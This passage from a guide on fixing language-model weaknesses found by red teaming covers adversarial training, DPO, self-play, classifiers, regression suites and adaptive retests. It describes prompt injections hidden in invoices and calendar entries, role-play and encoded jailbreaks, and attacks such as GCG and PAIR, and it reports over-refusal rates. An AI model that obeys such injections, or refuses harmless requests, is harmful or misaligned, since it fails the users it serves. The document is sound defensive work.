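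Training a classifier on variants of one example of each attack type cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered attacks, such as the same trick with a different cipher, more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from the variants. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants. However, the researchers had prepared the altered attacks in advance, and a real attacker could study the updated classifier before designing an attack.

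*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) went further by having the classifier detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them. The classifier reached its best performance after a median of two updates, but learned more slowly from attacks in Zulu or base64. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation. The messages looked so ordinary that the detector never flagged them, so the classifier learned nothing.

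Ming and colleagues describe a system that the security company Sangfor has used in production since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, all the harmless messages are close look-alikes, such as text that discourages gambling, so a classifier that blocks the whole subject will get them wrong. The system keeps every message that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new classifier on the data from every round so far.

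An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 with the old manual process. The system releases an update only if the classifier's F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the classifier misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples handle such languages poorly.

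The role-play update shows why the harmless examples matter. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play messages but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. The update reduced that 67% to under 2%, and the classifier still caught about 98% of the harmful messages. These figures come from Sangfor's own traffic, though the final classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks it had not trained on. The system handles only single messages and single exchanges, so it would not catch a problem that builds up over an hour. Sangfor also has a person confirm each threat, partly to prevent attackers from corrupting the training data.

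Rapid response suits harms that build up gradually, such as small thefts, because the developer can act before the losses grow. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single reply could do great damage. The damage may be done before anyone notices the reply, so even a fix within 24 hours may be too late.

### When to retrain the model

Retraining is usually the slowest fix, and it can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the finding. A reasonable rule is to start a special training run only if all three of these conditions hold:

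- The failure lies in what the model writes or decides, and permissions or product changes can't remove most of the harm.
- The failure survives rewording, and a classifier strict enough to catch it would block too many harmless messages.
- The harm expected before the next planned training run outweighs the cost of training and retesting, including possible damage to other behaviour.

If any condition fails, the team should fix the problem outside the model and save the finding for the next planned run. If the problem could cause a catastrophe, the team should restrict the product immediately and start work on retraining without waiting to see whether fixes outside the model hold.

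The refund attack doesn't meet the first condition, because the new checks in the tool remove most of the harm. The customer in distress is a stronger case for retraining. A classifier can pass a conversation to trained staff when someone mentions suicide, but many suicidal people never say so outright, and transferring every unhappy customer would overwhelm the staff. The bank can't retrain a rented model, so it should send the supplier the finding record and the harmless counterparts, and change the system prompt in the meantime. If the replies remain poor, the bank should have people handle those conversations or choose another model.

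The supplier may reach a different decision about the invoice, because its model also runs in other companies' products. Some of those products have tools that can do far more than the bank's, and the supplier can't rely on every customer to limit them. OpenAI was in a similar position with Atlas, and it retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

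## Retraining the model on what was found

Suppose the bank's supplier decides to retrain its model. The supplier has the bank's finding records for the invoice and the distressed customer, plus transcripts of about 3,000 successful attacks from its own red team and other customers. In adversarial training, a model trains on attacks that succeeded against it, each paired with the behaviour the developer wanted instead. The 3,000 transcripts aren't enough for this, because none includes the desired behaviour and many repeat the same trick.

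### From findings to training examples

The supplier should first remove duplicates by grouping the transcripts by tactic and keeping perhaps 50 from each group. Otherwise, if 2,000 of the transcripts use the same role-play, the model will mostly learn to recognise that role-play.

The supplier should then set aside some whole families of attack, such as every instruction hidden in a calendar entry, for testing only. It has to do this before anyone writes variants. If the supplier writes ten variants of the bank's invoice, trains on eight and tests on the other two, a good result may only mean that the model has memorized the invoice. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) uses separate tests for attacks seen in training, unseen attacks, and five other attack methods.

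A language model can turn each remaining attack into many variants by rewording it, translating it or putting it in another kind of document. Somebody then has to decide how the assistant should respond, and refusing is often wrong. The customer who uploads the malicious invoice may have asked an innocent question, which the assistant should answer. The distressed customer needs a reply that takes the danger seriously and offers a way to reach a person. A mental health specialist should write or at least check those examples.

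| Kind of example | Input | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An invoice with a hidden instruction to pay, and a question about the due date | The due date, and no refund |
| Request with a harmful side | "How do people fake invoices?" | The warning signs of a fake, but no method for making one |
| Harmless look-alike | An honest invoice that mentions refunds, and a question about its refund terms | The refund terms |
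| General data | A request to explain a mortgage statement | An ordinary explanation |

The look-alikes teach the model where the boundary lies, and the general data helps it keep its other abilities. Developers differ on the proportions. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that Meta used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat, and they tried to use far less by choosing the safety data more carefully.

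### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the desired responses. The training program gives it a prompt and the beginning of a response, checks the probability the model assigned to the next token, and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. It repeats this for every token of every example.

Supervised fine-tuning uses only good responses, while preference training uses pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Preference training suits red teaming because the log already contains the bad reply. For the distressed customer, the rejected response is the assistant's offer of a loan, and the preferred one is the specialist's reply.

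A popular way to train on such pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. But it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each pair, the program calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

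loss = −ln σ(β × m)

m = ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))

- x is the prompt, w is the preferred response (the "winner") and l is the rejected one (the "loser").
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of response w after prompt x.
- π_ref is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning.
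- m is the log-ratio margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one.
- β (beta) controls how closely the model stays to the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so m is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises m to 10 and β is 0.1, then β × m is 1, σ(1) is about 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313.

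A margin of 10 means that the odds of the specialist's reply over the loan offer have risen about 22,000-fold. Small changes to each token can produce this increase because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both replies are 100 tokens long, the margin reaches 10 when each token of the preferred reply becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

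Each pair's weight in the next update is proportional to σ(−β × m), which falls as the margin m grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 50. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. A larger β makes the loss flatten sooner. With β at 0.5, a margin of 10 would already bring the loss down to 0.007, and training would do little to move the model further from the reference.

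The loss depends only on the margin, so it also falls when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops further. The model may then stop offering loans to distressed customers and start writing a third reply that nobody has checked. The supplier therefore has to read the retrained model's replies as well as monitor the loss.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company used both kinds of training on Phi-3, a family of small models released in April 2024. Microsoft repeated a cycle of five stages.

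1. Staff assemble the safety data. They take public datasets, rewrite some of the responses with GPT-4, and add new examples for the weaknesses that the red team has reported.
2. The training team mixes this with its other data and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.
3. The team tests the resulting versions for safety and general quality, and picks release candidates.
4. A separate red team attacks the candidates.
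5. The team uses the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of data should cover.

A red-team finding could become either an example for the model to imitate or a preference pair, depending on which worked better. The red team acted as two kinds of attacker, each in both single messages and longer conversations.

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation of several messages |
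|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | GPT-4, run through PyRIT, keeps asking for harmful content over five or eight turns |
| Intermediate | Encodes the request, for example in base64, or adds a public jailbreak | Gets the model used to answering "yes", or starts innocently and escalates |

Testers ran the escalating conversations by hand. They also checked PyRIT's automatic scores and corrected the mistakes.

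After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The new training data targeted weaknesses that the same team had reported, so the figure is much better evidence that the models learned what Microsoft set out to teach than that they could resist an unfamiliar attack. It is also an average over several categories of harm. A fall of 95% in one category and 55% in another would give the same 75%, so a customer concerned about one category would want to see the figure for that category.

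The comparison covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much each round added. Microsoft reports that repeating the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single training run typically can. But when the red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a role-play spread over several messages still got the model to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested.

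### XSTest and the Phi-3 models

A model that refuses everything would also have shown a large fall in harmful responses. Microsoft checked for this with *XSTest*, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. They made the unsafe prompts by changing safe ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to "kill a person", so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

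Results for each type of prompt can show a developer problems they might miss in the total. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, but it refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

Microsoft's results for Phi-3 and some similar models were as follows.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
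| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft sees a familiar trade-off here, in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. The results in the table roughly fit that pattern, but some of the Phi-3 models' over-refusal was probably avoidable. Phi-3-medium refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and only about half as many of the harmless ones. Llama 3 did about as well as Phi-3-medium on the harmful prompts but refused only 6 harmless prompts, compared with Phi-3-medium's 31.

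*XSTest* consists of single questions in English, without jailbreaks, so a model can do well on it and still be easy to attack. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds conversations with several turns. It also labels the words in each prompt that may trigger a refusal, so an engineer can see which words need more look-alikes in the training data.

### Training the attacker and the target together

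In the Phi-3 cycle, people had to find new attacks in every round. The method that Ge and colleagues developed at Meta in 2023, called MART, trains an attacker model alongside the target. They began with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 2,400 prompts written by people, 1,700 of them for training. Each round went like this:

1. The attacker writes new prompts similar to the ones that worked in the last round.
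2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
5. The target trains on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score keeps flat refusals out of the training data. One prompt asked what to say to an accountant to skip taxes. The qualifying answer explained that skipping taxes is illegal, then listed questions about legal ways to save. A flat refusal to another prompt scored just as well for safety but scored too low on helpfulness to qualify.

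In this design, if the target answers each prompt only once, it trains on the attacks it already answered safely and learns nothing directly from the ones that succeeded. The researchers partly solved this by adding a cautionary instruction in the first round, which produced more safe answers to train on, and by collecting several answers to each prompt in the last round.

The share of unsafe answers, according to the safety reward model, fell in almost every round.

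| Test prompts | No red teaming | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's latest | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

That is a fall of 84.7% on the team's own prompts. But this reward model had also chosen the training data, so the target may have learned to get high scores from it. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or about 54%. Helpfulness dropped by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last on one test and hardly changed on another. The researchers stopped after four rounds because so few attacks still worked that they could no longer collect enough training data. They suggested using human testers or other attack methods at that point.

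### Self-play

Reinforcement learning lets both sides adapt continuously instead of once a round. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe, a single model plays both sides:

1. The program picks a request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request. A harmful one should stay harmful but become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
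3. As the defender, the same model answers, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A classifier decides whether the new request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The defender earns points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, and the other way round.
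6. The program updates the model in both roles. Smaller rewards encourage the right format and discourage the attacker from changing what the original request was about.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reached a point where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, every answer would be safe. However, "safe" here means rated safe by the model that gives the rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach that point.

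Their main comparison is with "defender-only" training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of attacks. To preserve the model's conversational quality, they also tried adding 30,000 ordinary answers written by the original model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | Attacks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | Safe prompts answered (*XSTest*) | Win rate in general chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
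|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only with ordinary answers | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with ordinary answers | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly did better on this test, though its training requests came from another part of the same collection. On a set of well-known public jailbreaks, the two kinds of training with ordinary answers had similar results, at about 10%. Self-play also cut the success rate of the refinement attack PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8%. It helped much less against an attacker that planned whole conversations, where the success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

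Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks is not a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. A judge compares two responses at a time, and both models learn from the comparisons through the DPO loss, with β set to 0.1. The attacker wins by getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If it were instead given the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender write gibberish.

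The researchers then ran three adaptive attacks on each model. The table gives their success rates.

| Target | Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
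| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame has a big lead on PAIR and TAP, but training the attacker may not account for most of it. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the success rate of fixed attacks against Qwen rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Having the judge score each response separately instead of comparing two raised the rates more, to 30.8% and 14.1%. A supplier with limited time might do better to improve its judge before it builds and trains an attacker model.

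### When the model memorises the attack

Every method that trains on known attacks risks teaching the model to recognize only those attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the defender-only model soon became almost perfect against the fixed set of attacks it trained on, but it was weaker than the self-play model against most others. Google similarly found that Gemini 2.5 resisted old injections far better than new ones adapted to it.

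In MART, Ge and colleagues tried replacing their attacker with GCG, which adds a string of odd-looking text to the end of a request. GCG drew the most harmful answers in the first round. After one round of training it lost much of its effect, probably because the strings are easy to recognise. But the target had become only modestly safer on ordinary prompts.

The usual remedy is more varied attacks. Self-play helps because a tactic stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

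Training against even a varied attacker has limits. AdvGame trained only against attacks in readable language, and GCG, which was not used in training, succeeded about three times as often as PAIR. This may be partly because GCG can also use the target model's gradients. A supplier that had tested only with readable attacks would have missed this weakness, which is a good reason to keep some attack families out of training and use them only for testing.

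### When the model refuses too much

Models often over-refuse because they have learned to associate refusal with the harmless words in harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that a model trained to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video may learn to refuse because of "can you help me" or "create a video" as well as "fake". They call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

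To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the researchers gave most of the training weight to harmless examples from a general collection, the model still refused 71%. It refused fewer requests as they were reworded further from the originals, down to 45%.

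To fix the problem, the researchers trained the model on the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 examples from the general collection.

| Harmless training data | Harmless look-alikes refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
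| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is useless, so the matched examples are the better choice. However, the model trained on them still refused 59% of the look-alikes, and it answered 8.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 1.4% after training with the general examples. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which makes the exact figures less reliable. The bank's 20 honest invoices are also matched examples, and they may be more useful to the supplier than thousands of unrelated questions.

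A developer can also miss over-refusal by choosing the wrong test. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1 answered slightly more of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, 88.0% instead of 84.4%. But the share it answered of harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The developer should write harmless prompts that imitate the attacks used in training, as well as ones that cover the same subjects.

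### When the model loses other abilities

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss researchers call the safety tax. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the model's performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if performance did not fall. If a model solved 70% of a set of maths problems before safety training and 62% afterwards, the tax is eight percentage points.

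Safety training can substantially reduce the accuracy of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training on direct refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of two such models by about 15 points each. Training on another safety dataset reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

Good safety results make it easy to play down the loss of other abilities. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a self-play method that cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 80.4% to 2.4%. They describe the model's other abilities as largely preserved, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and Llama 3's score on school maths fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. Most rival defences did as badly or worse, but a supplier whose customers use the model for calculations might not accept such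 a drop in maths performance.

One likely cause of the drop in reasoning accuracy is that a different model or a person wrote the safety examples, so the target has to learn an unfamiliar style of reasoning along with the refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting the safety data to resemble the target's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, without making the models less safe. Reasoning accuracy also tended to drop more when the data was less like the target's own writing.

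The ordinary answers that Liu and colleagues added work on a similar principle, since the original model wrote them. They brought the self-play model's win rate in general chat back up from 21.0% to 38.1%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Another remedy is model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early comparison in which merging did best, but notes that a slight loss remains even with the methods that help.

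### When old failures return

Training a model on new material, even harmless material, can make it forget things it learned earlier, including how to refuse. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six possible orders, and on both models the attack success rate ended up higher than before.

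The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some old safety examples into the new training data. The researchers added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless one with an answer. On Mistral 7B, replay brought the attack success rate 51 points below its starting level but raised refusals of difficult harmless prompts by 53 points.

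The researchers also tried a gentler method, distillation, on the same 500 examples. It trains the model to give each possible next token about the same score as the original model did, rather than to copy the supplied response. Attack success ended 5.4 points below the starting level, and refusals rose by only 5.1 points. Distillation suits a model that was already good enough, because it preserves the original's faults along with its strengths. Replay is the better choice for a model that still needs to become safer, as long as someone monitors its refusals. When the researchers combined the two methods, scores on the three tasks stayed about the same, so a team that checked only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

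Forgetting can also happen during safety training itself, when new attacks crowd out old ones. Wang and colleagues keep a pool of attacks that the defender has failed to resist and replay those with the highest priority:

priority = (1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the defender's latest reward on that attack, from 0 to 1, n is the number of times the program has replayed it, N is the size of the pool, and c sets the weight of the second term. An attack gets a high priority if the model still handles it badly or the program has rarely replayed it. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 2.4% with replay and 5.5% without it, and TAP's was 1.4% with replay and 5.2% without it.

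An attack leaves the pool as soon as the model handles it well enough, so testing on the pool can't show whether that attack starts working again. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* avoids some of the problem by retraining the original model in each round on all the data collected so far. Each round therefore takes more compute than the last, and the paper still lists forgetting over many rounds as an open problem.

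The bank could unintentionally cause the same damage by fine-tuning its own copy of the supplier's new model on old customer service chats. This might wipe out some of what the supplier had just taught the model about distressed customers. The bank should ask the supplier for the safety examples, mix them into its training data, and treat the result as a new, untested model.

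## Checking that a fix holds

The payments engineer has added the new checks to the bank's refund tool, and the supplier has retrained its model. Someone replays the invoice attack and it fails. The weakness may be gone, or the model may now resist only this one invoice. Four questions help to tell which, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the original attack still work? | Replay the exact conversation many times | The fix does not work, or nobody installed it |
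| Do variants of it work? | Try new wordings, languages and file types, written after the fix | The fix matched the wording and missed the weakness |
| Do unseen families of attack work? | Use families that nobody consulted while designing the fix | The improvement does not extend far beyond the training examples |
| Does an attacker who adapts to the fix succeed? | Tell skilled testers how the fix works and give them a budget | The fix only holds against people who do not know about it |

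The invoice attack originally worked in 7 of 20 replays. If the fix had done nothing, the attack would still fail seven times in a row about 5% of the time, so about ten straight failures are enough to show that something has changed. Showing that the attack now works less than 5% of the time takes about 60 straight failures. The engineer can test the refund tool without the model by sending it a request with somebody else's account number. Ordinary code should reject that request every time, so a single payment means the tool has a bug.

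Whoever writes the new variants should not have seen the supplier's training examples, or the variants will probably resemble them. The unseen families are those the supplier set aside before training, such as instructions hidden in calendar entries. Each family can provide only one valid test, because it is no longer unseen once the supplier has studied the failures and retrained on them. A supplier with six families in reserve might therefore use two to test each release candidate, a version it will ship if the tests go well.

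Suppose the retrained model fails on none of 60 replays, 2 of 200 variants and 31 of 100 calendar entries. The supplier could truthfully report that the bank's attack no longer works and that variants succeed 1% of the time. But the model has mostly learned to resist attacks in invoices, and another customer whose assistant reads calendars is still vulnerable.

### A regression suite in the build pipeline

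A fix can stop working after an unrelated change, such as a shorter system prompt. To catch this, the team can keep a regression suite, a stored set of past failures and harmless controls, and rerun it whenever the system changes. The suite can run in the build pipeline most software teams already have, which assembles and tests the product each time someone edits the code.

Each entry in the suite needs the smallest trigger from the finding record, a few variants, the harmless counterparts, and a rule for judging the result. Before adding an attack, the engineer should check that it succeeds against the version from before the fix, because an attack that already failed can't show that the fix works.

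Running everything after every edit would be slow and expensive, so the bank might split the work like this.

| When | What runs | Runs of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Direct checks of the refund tool, 50 of the worst past attacks, 50 harmless requests | 1 |
| Every night | 400 attacks and variants, 400 harmless requests | 5 |
| Every release candidate | The whole suite, plus fresh attacks from people and attacker models | 20 |

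That is 100 conversations per change, 4,000 per night and at least 16,000 per release candidate. The nightly run should go ahead even if nobody at the bank has edited anything, because the supplier may have changed the model.

The bank then has to decide how many failures should block a change. Blocking on any failure is right for the refund tool's own code, but it works badly for the model's replies, which vary from run to run. If each of the 50 attacks still succeeds 1% of the time, a rate the bank has decided to tolerate, there is a 39% chance that at least one will succeed when a change is tested. Engineers blocked that often for no reason will soon learn to dismiss the warning.

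One remedy is to rerun a failing case ten times and block the change only if it fails at least twice more. This rule blocks about one harmless change in 500. But if an edit brings the invoice attack back to its old success rate of 35%, the quick test has only about a one in three chance of catching it. The nightly test, which runs each case five times and applies the same rule, catches it about 81% of the time on the first night and 96% within two nights. For the worst harms, such as a leak of customer records, one failure that a person has confirmed should block the release even if nobody can reproduce it.

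Thresholds should also apply to each kind of attack separately, because an average can hide a weakness to one of them. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests that organisations publish success rates for each family of attack strategies with every model release, and hold back a deployment if results get worse on the three most important attack procedures or types of content. It also recommends a manual review when a model's results under different testing regimes are more than 15 percentage points apart. Cisco sells AI security products, but the first two suggestions are sensible and take little work. The 15-point rule is cruder, because a model that fails 1% of the time in one regime and 15% in another would escape review despite the fifteenfold difference.

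To keep these comparisons valid, the bank should record the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and keep them fixed between releases. When the judge's supplier eventually withdraws that version, the bank can run the new judge on the replies it saved from the last release. If the new judge raises the success rate on those old replies from 4% to 6%, a 6% result for the new release doesn't suggest that it is worse than the last one.

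### Replacing prompts that have leaked or worn out

A test suite gets weaker with age because public prompts end up in training data and developers fix what the well-known tests measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry marks the benchmark as saturated across 81 models, meaning that it no longer separates them well. The lab also marks the paired safe and unsafe prompts of Röttger and colleagues as saturated. The HarmBench results come from giving each model 400 harmful requests directly, whereas the original benchmark wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods. A model could therefore refuse every plain request and still be easy to jailbreak.

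Capability tests have the same problem. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, updated its test of factual knowledge by removing saturated and public questions, adding new ones, and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the company's overall index. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data.

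Even if the bank publishes nothing, it can leak its tests by sending the supplier a finding record, because the supplier may train on it. The bank sends the record partly for that purpose, so it should include some of the variants and keep the rest. To check an old prompt for leakage, a tester can write several new ones that exploit the same weakness and confirm that they work on an earlier version of the model. If the old prompts now succeed 1% of the time and the new ones 12%, the model has probably learned the old prompts. The tester should then use the new ones for measurement, but can keep the old ones in the nightly run, where a failure would still be worth knowing about.

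A fixed suite can also become less useful as the team gets used to it. The project *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI* tests models every Friday on a new sample from a pool of 29,362 prompts. The date determines the sample, so anyone can reproduce a past week's test. Changing the sample makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but it also causes some of the week-to-week variation in results. A team could run a fixed set of prompts for comparisons and add a changing sample.

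### Retesting with attackers who know the fix

A regression suite tests only known attacks, so a fix that passes may still fail against a new one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tailoring the attacks to each defence's design and using both automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks had the following success rates.

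| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
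| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. On a standard set of fixed injections, 2% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, and as few as 1% succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Data Sentinel missed almost nothing in its original tests even though they included some adaptive attacks, so a weak adaptive test can evidently mislead as badly as a fixed one.

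Human participants did better than the automated attacks. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, one automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans as a group succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools the results of hundreds of people.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all in the same way. They also gave themselves a lot of computing power, and in some cases more information than an outsider would normally have, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be for a fraudster to break it. They still see some use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But someone who had read only the original papers would have been badly wrong about almost all of the 12 defences.

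Newer safeguards have done better in some tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. But a safeguard that survives one kind of test may still fail another. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that defeated classifiers that had survived long human testing.

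For the bank, an adaptive retest could give two skilled testers a week with the fixed assistant, a description of its new safeguards, and an attacker model. The engineer who built the fix should first spend a day attacking it. Nasr and colleagues recommend this because the designer often knows best where a defence is weak, although designers also tend to miss the same weaknesses again. The report should give the time and money the testers spent before their first success. If they needed 20 minutes before the fix and three days after it, the fix is worth having even though the testers still got past it. If they never succeeded, the report should state the total time and money they spent trying.

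### Measuring refusals with matched requests

A retest also has to check for over-refusal, using harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes retraining NVIDIA's Nemotron models with tests that pair each request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should complete. Scale, which sells the retraining, ran both sets of requests before and after it.

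On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced the Safety Index, a public measure built on the same idea. The index tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, giving refusals more weight. The index covered 56 models at launch and uses five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, and the fifth checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

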